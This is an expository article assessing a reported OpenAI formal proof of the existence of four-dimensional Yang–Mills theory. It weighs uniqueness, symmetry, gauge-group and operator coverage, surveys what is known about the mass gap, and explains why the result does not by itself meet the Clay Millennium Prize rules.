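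Jaffe and Witten knew of no method for taking the limit to R⁴. A limit along some subsequence is much easier to get than a unique limit, because it requires only bounds that are the same for every size of box, and reflection positivity offers a standard way to find them. Such a limit can therefore be reached without understanding the theory at long distances, where the interaction is strong.

Divide the box into M equal blocks, with the number of blocks along each side a power of two, and let F be an observable in one block. The Schwarz inequality for the inner product (F, G) = ⟨(θF) G⟩, applied to F and the constant 1, gives

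|⟨F⟩|² ≤ ⟨(θF) F⟩.

If the mirror is a face of the block, the right-hand side contains two copies of F in neighbouring blocks. Reflecting this pair in another face gives four copies, and one can continue until there is a copy in every block:

|⟨F⟩| ≤ ⟨F₁F₂…F_M⟩^(1/M).

Suppose F is positive. The average on the right is then a ratio Z_F/Z, where Z is the total integral and Z_F is the same integral with all the copies of F included. If both lie between exp(−C·volume) and exp(C·volume), as in Balaban's bound on Z, their ratio is at most exp(2C·volume). Taking the M-th root replaces the volume of the box with that of a single block, so the bound on ⟨F⟩ does not depend on the size of the box. Enough bounds of this kind guarantee a limit along some subsequence.

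The accounts of OpenAI's proof do not indicate whether it uses this argument. A proof that does could establish existence in infinite volume without establishing uniqueness, because the argument uses no information about how distant regions affect each other.

### Is a limit along a subsequence enough?

The formal statement of the problem asks for "a" quantum Yang–Mills theory, so the limit does not have to be unique. But the result could still be only the "weak existence" that Jaffe and Witten reject, in which a limit exists but nobody has proved that it has the right properties. Some properties carry over to the limit without extra work, including reflection positivity, translation symmetry, and the rule that the order of the fields does not matter.

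Rotational symmetry is harder to prove because a torus has preferred directions. A straight path along one of its axes closes up after a length L, while a path in most other directions does not. If the infinite-volume limit were unique, the symmetry would still follow. Tilting every box by 30 degrees would give the rotated theory in the limit, and by uniqueness this would have to be the original theory. Without uniqueness, a proof has to establish the symmetry in some other way.

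Averaging the theory over all rotations would make it symmetric but could violate clustering, the axiom that distant groups of fields become independent. If the original theory had a preferred direction, every region of the averaged theory would share the same randomly chosen direction, however far apart the regions were.

Clustering can also fail for a more familiar reason. Below its critical temperature, a magnet can be magnetised up or down. Boundaries that favour one direction produce the corresponding state in the infinite-volume limit, and boundaries that favour neither produce an equal mixture of the two. Suppose each atom's spin is 1 or −1, and averages 0.9 in the "up" state and −0.9 in the "down" state. In the mixture, the average spin is zero, but the average product of two distant spins is 0.81, because both belong to the same state. A quantum field theory with this property has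 more than one vacuum, which the Wightman axioms forbid.

Physicists expect pure Yang–Mills theory with Wilson's action to have a single vacuum, so they also expect a unique limit. If a proof produced a mixture, it could probably be repaired, because one can usually split a mixture into parts that each have one vacuum, as with the magnet, and then check that a part still qualifies as Yang–Mills theory.

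Rotational symmetry and clustering are both among the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms. If the Lean theorem includes all the axioms, it covers both properties, and the missing uniqueness does not affect requirements 2 and 4. If it includes only the properties that carry over automatically, the theorem is close to weak existence. The committee's reported verdict makes the first possibility more likely, because a theory without rotational symmetry in Euclidean space would not obey special relativity in real time, and physicists checking whether the definitions were standard are unlikely to have missed that.

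### Recovering the symmetry from the lattice

The lattice also breaks rotational symmetry at short distances. This changes a correlation at distance r by a relative amount of order (a/r)², up to logarithms, where a is the lattice spacing. The change is about one per cent at ten lattice steps, and it disappears in the continuum limit as a goes to zero.

The local operators need a separate argument. The stress tensor is an example. In four dimensions, the classical Yang–Mills stress tensor has nine independent components. Six are off-diagonal, such as T₁₂, and three are differences between diagonal ones, such as T₁₁ − T₂₂. No symmetry of the lattice turns one kind into the other, so each needs its own correction factor when one builds the operator from lattice variables. In the continuum, a rotation by 45 degrees turns T₁₂ into half of T₂₂ − T₁₁, so the two factors must have exactly the right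 ratio. Otherwise, the stress tensor depends on direction even though the underlying theory does not.

A theorem could establish rotational symmetry for one set of observables but not for others. Symmetry for Tr F² or for Wilson loops would be good evidence that the continuum theory is symmetric, but it would not provide the stress tensor needed for requirement 6.

### Which gauge groups?

Douglas and colleagues write of "Quantum Yang-Mills theory" without naming a group. A theorem for SU(2) alone would be considerably restricted, and Antipov would probably have mentioned that alongside the report's caveats about the mass gap and the infinite-volume limit. The report includes no such caveat, so a restriction is unlikely but possible.

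There are also mathematical reasons to expect a general theorem. One can realise every compact simple group as a group of unitary matrices, so Wilson's action makes sense for all of them. Asymptotic freedom holds for all of them too. The general formula is

b₀ = 11C/48π²,

where C is a positive number that depends on the group. It equals N for SU(N), 4 for the smallest exceptional group, G₂, and 30 for the largest, E₈. A larger C makes the coupling fall faster at short distances, but the structure of the argument stays the same. A method that controls the short-distance theory for SU(2) should therefore work for the other groups, with different constants.

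A formal proof may still cover fewer groups than its method allows. Defining SU(N) in Lean is easier than writing a proof that handles an arbitrary compact simple group, so someone formalising a long argument might cover only SU(N). A theorem about every SU(N) would include the group of the strong force, the one that matters most to physicists. But it would meet requirement 1 only in part, because it would leave out most of the SO(N) and Sp(N) groups and all five exceptional groups.

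### How many operators, and how close an agreement?

Requirement 5 asks for a local operator for every gauge-invariant polynomial in the curvature and its covariant derivatives. There are infinitely many of these, but they can be sorted by dimension. Apart from constants, the lowest dimension is 4, because the trace of a single F is zero. F has six independent components, so there are 21 products of the form Tr FᵢⱼFₖₗ. Rotations mix them only within certain groups:

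- Tr F² itself.
- One similar expression, Tr F∗F, whose integral measures the field's topological class.
- The nine components of the classical stress tensor.
- Ten others, which behave under rotations like the part of Einstein's curvature that describes gravitational waves.

A proof that constructed only Tr F² would thus cover only one of the 21 operators at the lowest dimension. That might be enough to identify the theory, since several correlation functions of Tr F² distinguish Yang–Mills from the theories most similar to it, but it would not satisfy requirement 5. Because the list of operators is infinite, a proof needs a general argument that works up to any given dimension, rather than a separate construction for each operator.

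The quantum stress tensor also has a nonzero trace, in addition to the nine components of the classical one. Classical Yang–Mills theory has no preferred scale in four dimensions, so the trace T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ is zero. In the quantum theory, the running of the coupling introduces a scale, and the trace becomes a multiple of Tr F², with a coefficient proportional to b₀ at leading order. A construction of the stress tensor should reproduce this relation, which would be a good test of whether its operators are consistent with one another.

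"Agreement" with perturbation theory can mean different things as well. For two copies of Tr F² at distance r, remove the leading behaviour by defining

R(r) = r⁸ ⟨Tr F²(x) Tr F²(0)⟩ / g⁴(r).

The least one could ask is that R(r) approach the predicted constant C₀ as r goes to zero. A much stronger condition is that for every n there is a number Kₙ such that, at small enough distances,

|R(r) − (C₀ + C₁g²(r) + … + Cₙg²ⁿ(r))| ≤ Kₙ g²ⁿ⁺²(r).

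Perturbation theory supplies all the coefficients. The series does not have to converge, because n stays fixed while r shrinks. The two conditions differ considerably in practice because the coupling falls slowly. For SU(3), g² is still about 0.52 at r = 10⁻⁶/Λ. At any distance physicists can measure, the terms after C₀ remain noticeable.

Jaffe and Witten's phrase "as described in textbooks" fits the stronger condition better, because textbooks give the procedure for calculating every term. But Jaffe and Witten single out the operator product expansion with the singularities "predicted by asymptotic freedom", and the leading terms already determine those singularities. A proof of the correct leading behaviour for all operators would meet requirement 6 on a reasonable reading, but checking any number of terms for Tr F² alone would not.

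If the committee identified the theory by its construction, as a limit of Wilson's lattice theories that remains interacting, that would not establish how the theory's local operators behave. One would expect them to behave as predicted, but someone would still have to prove it.

### Is the existence half finished?

The text of the problem and the judgment of the committee both support the view that it is finished. The formal statement requires a non-trivial theory on R⁴ that satisfies the axioms, but not uniqueness. Jaffe, who helped write that statement and the footnote rejecting weak existence, sat on the committee. Antipov reports both the committee's opinion that the first part of the problem is solved and the caveat about the infinite-volume limit. If his report is accurate, the people who knew best what the footnote was meant to exclude gave a favourable verdict despite the missing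 uniqueness. They had also been willing to find fault, having rejected OpenAI's first formal theorem as too weak.

Someone who thinks the problem is only partly solved can reply that the committee set out to answer a narrower question. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues described their task as checking whether the definitions were standard and whether the formal and informal proofs agreed. A theory can count as a Yang–Mills theory without having an operator for every polynomial in F. Antipov's later article describes the 10 November assessment as positive but with several unresolved questions, and the mass gap need not be the only important one.

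A further objection is that the existence theorem may be of limited use in proving the mass gap. The official problem asks for one theory that both exists and has a gap. If the infinite-volume theory comes from a compactness argument, the theorem does not single out one limit. A later proof of the gap would then have to cover every possible limit, or at least show that one of them has a gap. It could also take the infinite-volume limit again by its own methods, but then only the finite-volume part of OpenAI's construction would carry over. A gap uniform in the volume might well lead to uniqueness too, so the missing uniqueness may be closer to the mass-gap half of the problem than to the existence half.

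On balance, the first view is more convincing. The existence half of the problem, as Jaffe and Witten stated it, is probably settled. Uniqueness would be a desirable addition, but they did not ask for it. This assessment could change if the Lean theorem turned out to cover only some gauge groups, or to lack clustering or most of the local operators. Any of these gaps would mean the theorem falls short of the official problem, though the construction would still be valid.

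### Why QCD does not count

OpenAI treated the existence of the pure theory as part of a larger result on QCD and the Standard Model, but the Millennium problem is about the pure theory. Jaffe and Witten list gauge theories with additional fields among the natural extensions of the problem, so a proof about QCD would go beyond the question without helping to answer it.

The quarks in QCD weaken asymptotic freedom without destroying it:

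b₀ = (33 − 2n)/48π²,

where n is the number of types of quark. Nature has six, which leaves b₀ at 21/33, or about 64 per cent, of its value in the pure theory. With 17 or more types it would be negative, and the argument for a continuum limit would fail. Quarks also complicate the average over all fields. Two quark fields change sign when their order is reversed, so ordinary numbers cannot represent them, and the average is no longer an ordinary probability measure.

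Even a complete construction of QCD with a mass gap would not settle the official problem, because it would cover only one gauge group and its gap might have a different origin. The gap in QCD is set by the mass of the pion, which is light because the lightest quarks are light. Pure Yang–Mills theory has no pions, so its gap has to come from the gluons alone. If two or more types of quark had exactly zero mass, physicists would expect QCD to contain massless pions and have no gap. For this reason, Jaffe and Witten speak only of a "possible" mass gap in theories with additional fields.

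### The SU(5) theory and the missing Higgs field

The most ambitious claim concerns a grand unified theory, which according to DoNews would describe the Standard Model at very small scales. Such a theory would be useful because the Standard Model probably has no continuum limit. One of its three gauge groups is U(1), whose coupling grows at short distances, as in electromagnetism. Grand unification puts U(1), the SU(2) of the weak force and the SU(3) of the strong force inside one larger group, which in the simplest version is SU(5). With the three families of matter found in nature and no other fields, b₀ is 43/48π² for SU(5), compared with 55/48π² for the pure theory. Because b₀ is still positive, the combined coupling goes to zero at short distances, which makes a continuum limit plausible.

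The matter in this theory is chiral, meaning that left-handed and right-handed particles respond differently to the gauge field. This is true of the weak force in nature, and it is notoriously hard to reproduce on a lattice. The simplest lattice version of a derivative is the difference between two neighbouring values,

(ψ(x + a) − ψ(x − a))/2a.

For a wave with momentum p, this gives i sin(pa)/a times the wave. It vanishes at p = 0, as it should, but also at p = π/a, which produces an unwanted second particle. In four dimensions there are 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one, eight left-handed and eight right-handed, all with the same charges. In QCD one can make the extra particles very heavy, but in a chiral theory the mass term needed to do this would break the gauge symmetry. A rigorous construction of an SU(5) theory with chiral matter would therefore be a notable result, but it would be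 even further from the pure Yang–Mills theory of the Millennium problem than QCD is.

On 25 November, the day the committee released the material, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an unnamed reader who called the work a publicity stunt. The reader said it was "simply fraudulent" for OpenAI to describe the SU(5) construction as "a unified completion of the Standard Model", because the construction has no Higgs field and no account of how its symmetry breaks.

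The objection is physically sound. SU(5) has 24 gauge fields, and the Standard Model has 12. Something has to give the other 12 very large masses, because otherwise they would carry forces that nobody observes. A second symmetry breaking must then give mass to the particles that carry the weak force and leave the photon massless. In the usual SU(5) theory, Higgs fields cause both breakings and also allow quarks and electrons to have mass. Without them, the theory has the right matter and a group that contains the right forces, but there is no reason to think it resembles the observed world at longer distances.

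The Higgs field may have been left out deliberately. It is a scalar field with a quartic self-interaction, and in four dimensions such a field on its own has only a trivial continuum limit. Coupling it to a gauge field can help avoid this, but only if the couplings are related in special ways. Leaving the Higgs field out keeps the theory asymptotically free, but it also removes the feature that would connect the theory to the Standard Model.

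The Higgs field does not disappear at high energies, so a theory without it has different contents even far above the masses of the heavy particles, where symmetry breaking has little effect. It is therefore a weak defence to say that a completion at short distances need only describe physics at those energies. A better defence would be that the strong SU(5) interaction breaks the symmetry by itself. Physicists have studied mechanisms of this kind, but someone would have to show that this happens here and yields the Standard Model. An existence proof based on asymptotic freedom does not address that question, which is about long distances.

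The physics alone does not support the charge of fraud, because an overstated description does not show an intention to deceive. The committee has not taken a side, and Douglas and colleagues said that releasing the material was not an endorsement.

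## What is known about the mass gap?

OpenAI announced an existence proof and did not claim to have proved a mass gap. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues described their task as checking the proof of "the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory". They did not mention a mass gap then or in their statement of 25 November.

There was no sign of a later proof by early December. On 1 December Antipov wrote that AI had not proved the mass gap and that nobody had won the million-dollar prize. Three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute published an update on the Millennium problems that discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations but not Yang–Mills theory. The committee has not said whether any other submission it received concerns the gap.

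### A theory can exist without a gap

Two free theories are enough to show that existence does not imply a gap. The first is a scalar field of mass m. Jaffe and Witten give its Euclidean two-point function as the inverse of the operator −∇² + m². In four dimensions this is

D(r) = m K₁(mr) / (4π²r),

where K₁ is a Bessel function. At large distances D(r) behaves like exp(−mr)/r^(3/2), and the theory has a gap of exactly m.

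The second is the Maxwell field without charges. Mathematicians can construct it and verify the axioms for the field strength F, so it exists in the same sense. Setting m = 0 in the formula above gives 1/(4π²r²). Each F contains a derivative of the potential, so the correlation between two F's has two more derivatives and falls like 1/r⁴.

The difference comes from the energies of the states that each field creates, since a state of energy E contributes a term that decays like exp(−Et). For the massive field every E is at least m, but a photon can have any positive energy. The number of photon states near energy E grows like E², and the weight with which F creates each one grows like E, so the correlation is proportional to

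∫ E³ exp(−Et) dE = 6/t⁴, with E running from 0 to infinity.

When the distance doubles from 10/m to 20/m, the correlation of the massive field falls by a factor of more than 60,000, while the correlation of F falls by a factor of 16, as it does for every doubling.

Even an interacting, asymptotically free theory can probably lack a gap. One example is QCD with 16 types of massless quark, one fewer than the number that would destroy asymptotic freedom. Its constant b₀ is only 1/48π², and the next term in the formula for the running coupling has the opposite sign. The coupling should therefore stop growing at long distances, at g² ≈ 0.52. William Caswell noticed this effect in 1974, and Tom Banks and Alexander Zaks worked it out in 1982. Physicists expect the theory's correlations to fall as powers of the distance, as those of the non-interacting Maxwell field do. The argument rests on a calculation,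 not a theorem, but it makes it very unlikely that anyone could derive a gap from asymptotic freedom alone.

Jaffe and Witten point out that classical Yang–Mills theory describes massless waves that travel at the speed of light, as Maxwell's theory does. Any mass gap in the quantum theory would therefore be entirely a quantum effect.

### Why a gap in a box is not enough

Let Δ(L) be the lowest energy above the vacuum on a torus of side L. The gap is uniform in the volume if a single number Δ > 0 satisfies Δ(L) ≥ Δ for all sufficiently large L.

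The photon fails this test because its Δ(L) is 2π/L. In a box one femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ m) wide, about the size of a proton, the photon's gap is 1.24 GeV, a typical energy for the strong force. In a box one metre wide, it is about a millionth of an electronvolt. So a gap of about 1 GeV in a box the size of a proton is no evidence that a theory has a gap in infinite volume.

Yang–Mills theory in a very small box does have a gap that physicists can calculate, and its origin is interesting. Jaffe and Witten mention the view that the full mass gap comes from the quartic term (A∧A)² in the action. The obvious difficulty is that this term is zero whenever the components of A commute, so the field can grow in those directions at no cost. Jaffe and Witten cite a 1983 paper by Barry Simon on quantum mechanics problems with the same feature. The simplest has two variables and the energy operator

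H = −∂²/∂x² − ∂²/∂y² + x²y².

A classical particle with y = 0 can run off along the x-axis for ever. A quantum particle cannot, because the valley around the axis gets narrower as x increases, and squeezing a quantum particle costs energy. For a fixed x, the operator −∂²/∂y² + x²y² is a harmonic oscillator with lowest energy |x|. The same holds with x and y exchanged. Taking half of each inequality gives

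H ≥ ½(−∂²/∂x² − ∂²/∂y² + |x| + |y|).

The potential on the right grows in every direction, so the particle stays confined and its energies are separate.

In a small box, the fields that are constant in space behave in much the same way. Martin Lüscher showed in 1983 that their lowest energies are proportional to g^(2/3)/L, where g is the running coupling at distance L. The resulting gap shrinks as the box grows. By the one-loop formula for SU(3), g² rises from 1.04 to 3.1 as L grows from a thousandth to a tenth of the length 1/Λ. The factor g^(2/3) therefore rises by about 44 per cent while 1/L falls by a factor of 100, so the gap shrinks to about a seventieth of its original size. It can stop shrinking only if its dependence on L changes at strong coupling, where the calculation no longer applies.

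The mechanism fails in supersymmetric versions of the problem, where particles of the opposite type cancel the energy cost of the narrow valley. Bernard de Wit, Lüscher and Hermann Nicolai proved in 1989 that the energies in these versions form a continuous range down to zero.

### The evidence from simulation

Since the pure theory has no quarks, its particles can only be lumps of gluon field, which physicists call glueballs. If there is a gap, m should be the mass of the lightest glueball. To measure it, one generates many lattice configurations with Wilson's weight and adds up small loops over all of space at each time. Let C(t) be the correlation between these sums at times t apart. At large t the lightest state dominates, and

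am ≈ ln( C(t) / C(t + a) ).

The main difficulty is noise. C(t) falls exponentially, but its random error hardly falls, so the signal is lost after a few steps. Colin Morningstar and Mike Peardon reduced this problem in the 1990s by using a lattice with shorter steps in time than in space. They also combined loops of many shapes to resemble the glueball as closely as possible, which removes most of the heavier states from the start.

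A 1999 estimate put the mass of the lightest SU(3) glueball, which has spin 0, at about 1.73 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 GeV. In 2020 Andreas Athenodorou and Michael Teper obtained 1.65 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 0.03 GeV. The next states are a spin-2 glueball near 2.4 GeV and a spin-0 glueball near 2.6 GeV whose parity is opposite to that of the lightest.

These values depend on a convention, because no experiment can measure a world without quarks. The simulation determines the ratio m/√σ ≈ 3.4, where σ is the energy per unit length of the field between two distant quarks. Athenodorou and Teper's conversion amounts to taking √σ as about 0.485 GeV. Another common choice, 0.44 GeV, would give a mass of 1.5 GeV. The uncertainty in the conversion does not affect whether m is zero.

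A mass in GeV corresponds to a length through the constant ħc ≈ 0.197 GeV·fm. For a mass of 1.7 GeV the correlation length is

1/m = 0.197/1.7 ≈ 0.12 fm,

about a seventh of the radius of a proton. At a distance of 1 fm, the factor exp(−mr) is already down to about 0.0002.

Simulations also test whether the mass gap persists as the box grows. Doubling the box's width would halve the lowest energy of a photon, but the glueball mass does not change noticeably once the box is a few times wider than a proton's radius. Athenodorou and Teper have simulated SU(N) for N up to 12, and found that the ratio m/√σ falls slowly from about 3.8 for SU(2) towards about 3.1 for very large N, with no sign of approaching zero. Simulators have studied far fewer of the other groups, and the official problem covers all of them.

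Nobody in the field seriously doubts the gap on this evidence, but it is not a proof. Brooks (2026), in the New Scientist article *Reality's glue*, says that numerical work shows the theory matches experiment, while a rigorous proof of the gap remains elusive. On nLab's discussion forum, Urs (2018) compared simulations of confinement and the gap to checking the Riemann hypothesis case by case, which neither proves nor explains it. If anything, this comparison overstates the rigor of the simulations, because a computer can rigorously verify that a particular zero of the zeta function lies on the critical line, whereas each glueball mass is a statistical estimate on a finite lattice, extrapolated to zero spacing.

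A simulation could also miss a very light state if the chosen loops rarely create it or if it appears only in enormous boxes. Some models of two-dimensional quantum magnets look the same on every lattice up to a huge size and then change their behaviour. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can decide, for every model in a certain class that includes these, whether the infinite system has a gap. There is no reason to think Yang–Mills theory behaves this way, but only a proof could rule that out.

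### Proofs at strong coupling

On a coarse lattice, mathematicians have proved a gap. When g² is large, the parameter β in Wilson's weight is small, the weight is nearly constant, and the link matrices are almost independent. One can therefore expand the weight of each plaquette,

exp(β Re Tr Uₚ) = 1 + β Re Tr Uₚ + …,

and multiply out. The result is a sum over sets of plaquettes. Most of the terms vanish, because the average of a matrix U over the whole of SU(3) is zero, and a link that occurs in only one plaquette therefore contributes nothing. The plaquettes that remain have to fit together into closed surfaces.

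Take two parallel plaquettes n steps apart. The smallest surface that joins them is a square tube with 4n plaquettes in its walls. For SU(3) each of these contributes a factor 1/(3g²), so the correlation is roughly (1/(3g²))⁴ⁿ. Comparing this with exp(−amn) gives

am ≈ 4 ln(3g²).

Konrad Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved in 1978 that correlations still decay exponentially when the other terms are included. The number of connected sets of k plaquettes that contain a given plaquette is at most Kᵏ for some constant K, and each set contributes at most (cβ)ᵏ for another constant c. If Kcβ is less than 1, the sum over all sets converges. A set that connects two regions n steps apart has at least about n plaquettes, so the correlation between the regions falls at least as fast as (Kcβ)ⁿ. This bound does not depend on the size of the lattice, so it gives the same lower bound on the mass gap for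 every volume. Jaffe and Witten describe such cluster expansions as a central tool of constructive field theory.

In 2022 Hao Shen, Rongchan Zhu and Xiangchan Zhu proved a gap by a different method, using the random evolution from stochastic quantisation, which is well defined on a lattice. Under this evolution, the curvature of SU(N) draws nearby configurations together, while the Wilson action can push them apart, but only at a rate proportional to β. When β is small enough for the curvature effect to be stronger, the influence of the starting configuration decays exponentially in time. Each link responds only to its neighbours, so distant links have little time to influence each other, and correlations decay exponentially with distance as well. The argument also shows that the infinite-volume limit is unique.

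In four dimensions, their condition for SU(N) amounts to g²N > 96. For SU(3) this means g² > 32, whereas simulations typically use g² ≈ 1. At g² = 32, the formula am ≈ 4 ln(3g²) gives am ≈ 18, so the correlation length is about a twentieth of a lattice step, too short for the theory to resemble one in continuous space. Jaffe and Witten accordingly list strongly coupled lattice theory among the "highly oversimplified models" in which one can see the gap.

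### How far this is from the continuum

The continuum theory requires the gap in lattice units, am, to go to zero while m stays fixed. Since m is proportional to the scale Λ, the running-coupling formula gives

am = C exp(−1/(2b₀g²)),

where C is a constant. For SU(3), 1/(2b₀) is 7.18. If g² goes from 1 to 0.5, then 1/g² goes from 1 to 2, and am must shrink by a factor of

exp(7.18) ≈ 1,300.

The next term in the formula reduces this factor to about 980. Both numbers are only estimates, because further corrections still matter at g² = 1. Reducing g² from 0.5 to 0.25 shrinks am by another factor of more than a million.

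In simulations with g² = 1, the lattice spacing is about 0.09 fm, so the correlation length is about 1.3 steps. At g² = 0.5 it would be roughly 1,300 steps, and a box ten correlation lengths wide would contain about 3 × 10¹⁶ lattice sites, far too many to simulate directly. No fixed value of g² is small enough for a proof, because the continuum limit takes g² to zero.

The strong-coupling formula gives am ≈ 4.4 at g² = 1, about six times the simulated value, and reaches zero at g² = 1/3, where the true gap should be small but positive. Adding more terms improves the estimate, but an expansion in 1/g² cannot produce the exponential above at small g² unless one can continue it far beyond the range where it converges.

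The U(1) lattice theory shows that a gap at strong coupling need not persist at weak coupling. The strong-coupling expansion gives this theory a gap too, but at weaker coupling a phase transition ends the area law and a massless photon appears. A proof for Yang–Mills theory must therefore use the fact that the group is non-commutative. For SU(5) and larger groups, simulations with Wilson's action also find an abrupt transition between strong and weak coupling, although the theory appears to have a gap on both sides. Changing the action can avoid this transition, but its existence shows that the weak-coupling theory need not be a smooth continuation of the strong-coupling one.

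### Confinement and the area law

The strong-coupling expansion also yields Wilson's area law. For a loop with sides of R and T steps, the cheapest surface is now a flat sheet that fills the loop. It has RT plaquettes, so

⟨W⟩ ≈ (1/(3g²))^(RT) = exp(−a²σRT), with a²σ ≈ ln(3g²).

The constant σ is the string tension, which also sets the scale of the glueball masses. Between two distant quarks, the gluon field forms a narrow tube, which Antipov compares to a stretched string. The tube has an energy of about 1 GeV per femtometre, equivalent to a force of about 16 tonnes' weight. At strong coupling, the ratio m/√σ is 4√(ln(3g²)), which varies with g² and is about 8.5 at g² = 32. In the continuum limit, the ratio must approach a fixed value, which is 3.4 for SU(3) in the simulations.

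In 1980 Michael Creutz simulated SU(2) on lattices of up to ten steps in each direction and measured the string tension from strong to weak coupling. Jaffe and Witten cite this work as evidence. The string tension agreed with the strong-coupling formula at large g², then changed within a narrow range of g² to the exponential that asymptotic freedom predicts. Creutz found no sign of the phase transition that occurs in U(1).

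Neither the area law nor the mass gap implies the other in general, though people often treat them as the same problem. Adding a free Maxwell field that interacts with nothing to a theory with an area law leaves the original Wilson loops unchanged, so the area law still holds, but the massless photons remove the gap. Conversely, a Higgs field can give every particle a mass without producing an area law. In 1984, Tadeusz Balaban, David Brydges, John Imbrie and Arthur Jaffe proved a gap for lattice Higgs models in a regime where Wilson loops are expected to decay with their perimeter rather than their area.

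Physicists expect a mass gap even for some groups in the official problem whose large Wilson loops have no area law. The string between two test charges can break if gluons can gather around each charge and cancel it. Gluons cannot cancel the charge of a single quark in SU(3), but in the exceptional group G₂ three gluons can cancel any charge of the basic type, so large Wilson loops have no area law. The same is true in principle for F₄ and E₈. The official problem requires a gap for these groups too. Antipov explains that real QCD has no exact area law either, because the string breaks by creating a quark and an antiquark.

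Jaffe and Witten list confinement and the mass gap as separate properties of the strong force. In 2021 Chatterjee proved a connection between them for lattice theories whose gauge group, like SU(3), contains elements other than the identity that commute with every element of the group. If correlations in such a theory decay exponentially for every choice of boundary conditions, then the energy needed to separate two test charges grows without bound as the distance increases, which means the charges are confined. This condition is stronger than a gap in a single infinite-volume theory, and the result does not show that the energy grows in proportion to the distance.

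### What a proof would have to add

A mass gap would follow from a proof that correlations decay exponentially in the lattice theories used to construct the continuum theory. For any gauge-invariant local operator with average zero, the correlation between copies at x and y would have to be at most K exp(−C|x−y|), with distances in physical units. The constant K may depend on the operator, but the rate C must be positive and the same for all operators, all sufficiently small lattice spacings and all sufficiently large boxes. The strong-coupling proofs give a bound of this form for all boxes, but only at a fixed coupling, where the decay length 1/C shrinks to zero with the lattice spacing.

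The remaining difficulty is proving such a bound for the lattice theories in OpenAI's construction. The gap in the continuum would then follow with little extra work, because an inequality that holds at every step also holds in the limit, even if the limit exists only along a subsequence.

The most direct plan is to continue Balaban's averaging steps to longer distances. Once the lattice spacing exceeds the correlation length, distant blocks should be almost independent, and a cluster expansion like Osterwalder and Seiler's could complete the proof. But the averaging must first cross a range of scales where the coupling is too strong for an expansion in small fields and too weak for an expansion in 1/g². In 2007, Terry Tomboulis proposed crossing this range for SU(2) by comparing the true theory with a simplified averaging rule that is easy to follow. K. R. Ito and Seiler found a crucial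 step of his argument incomplete, and specialists did not accept it as a proof.

Another possibility is to find variables in which the gap is visible from the start. Jaffe and Witten describe a case where this works, a gas of positive and negative electric charges. The force between two test charges in this gas decays exponentially with distance, because charges of the opposite sign gather around each one. The proof rewrites the sum over all positions of the charges as an integral over a field φ with an interaction proportional to cos(λφ). Near its maximum the cosine is approximately 1 − ½λ²φ², and the quadratic term acts as a mass for φ.

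This idea has already produced a gap in a three-dimensional U(1) lattice gauge theory, whose magnetic charges form such a gas, as Alexander Polyakov recognised in the 1970s. Markus Göpfert and Gerhard Mack proved in 1982 that the theory has a gap and an area law at every coupling. At weak coupling the gap is exponentially small in 1/g², so it cannot be found from a power series in g². The same is true of four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. But the change of variables requires a commutative group, and nobody has found an equally exact one for SU(2) or SU(3). Nathan Seiberg and Witten found a related description in 1994 for certain supersymmetric theories in four dimensions, which have additional fields that the official problem does not include.

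A third approach uses the suspected equivalence with string theory at large N. Jaffe and Witten thought this might clearly explain both the gap and confinement, though they knew of no effective method for the theory without matter. Chatterjee has since proved a version of the idea for SO(N) lattice theories at strong coupling. He showed that as N goes to infinity, the average of a Wilson loop can be written as a sum over possible string histories. His result has the same limitation as the other strong-coupling theorems. Simulations suggest that the large-N theory is a good guide to SU(3), although its value of m/√σ is about a tenth lower.

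### Does the new construction help at long distances?

Few people have published opinions on the mass gap since the announcement. Jaffe and Witten had expected that proving a uniform gap would need new ideas even after a complete construction on a torus.

The case for their view is still strong. A construction based on asymptotic freedom works because the interaction is weak at short distances. The example with 16 types of quark suggests that the same kind of construction could also work for a theory with no gap.

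OpenAI's proof may still help to establish a mass gap. If it follows the effective action from scale to scale, it contains a rigorous description of the theory at some small but fixed physical distance, with errors that do not depend on the original lattice. Any attempt like Tomboulis's would need to start from such a description, and nobody had a complete one before. If the Lean files state the proof's estimates as separate results, a later proof could also use them without anyone having to recheck them.

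How useful the estimates are would depend on their constants. If they hold for all couplings up to g² = 0.5, the scaling formula gives about ten doublings of the lattice spacing between the last controlled scale and one where the correlation length is about a single lattice step. A computer-assisted proof might conceivably cover that range, though the effective action has infinitely many terms to control. If the estimates hold only up to g² = 0.1, there are about ninety doublings. Proofs in constructive field theory usually assume that the coupling is "sufficiently small" without giving a number, so anyone who wants to use this proof for the mass gap would first have to find that number.

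## What follows for the prize?

OpenAI's existence theorem cannot win the million dollars by itself, because the Clay Mathematics Institute awards a Millennium Prize only for a complete solution. The conditions are in the Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in September 2018. The Institute's web page *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* still listed them as current in late November 2026.

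### No award for half a problem

A solution has to answer the problem as officially described, and the Institute alone decides whether it is complete. The Yang–Mills description requires a proof of both existence and a mass gap, so an existence theorem alone does not qualify, even if it meets every other requirement. The rules provide no smaller award for partial progress, except for some kinds of counterexample.

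Another clause excludes papers that address only "closely related scientific questions". OpenAI's results on QCD and the SU(5) theory fall under this clause, as would a simulation of the glueball mass, however precise.

The Institute can also reward partial progress with its Clay Research Award. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) mentions that some of the breakthroughs that preceded the Navier–Stokes solution had won this award, and the Institute could honour work on the existence of Yang–Mills theory in the same way. It could also change the prize rules, but it has given no sign of wanting to award the prize for a partial solution.

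The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems*, its book of official descriptions, states that the problems have no time limit, so the Yang–Mills prize remains available for a proof of the mass gap.

### Publication

The rules require a solution to appear first in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. The journal must have a named editorial board, an editor who can identify suitable referees, and a published refereeing process that the Institute considers adequate. It must also be listed in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database. The Institute keeps no list of approved journals, gives no advice on where to submit, and does not accept direct submissions.

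OpenAI's Yang–Mills proofs are on GitHub, which has no referees, so posting them there did not meet this condition. The manuscript is very long, which may make it awkward to turn into a journal article. A natural way to shorten it would be to print a readable outline and leave the details to the Lean files, but the Institute does not consider supplementary material from an author. If it counted the Lean files as such, it would have to judge the outline alone. The rules do not mention formal proofs, so publishing the whole argument would be safer.

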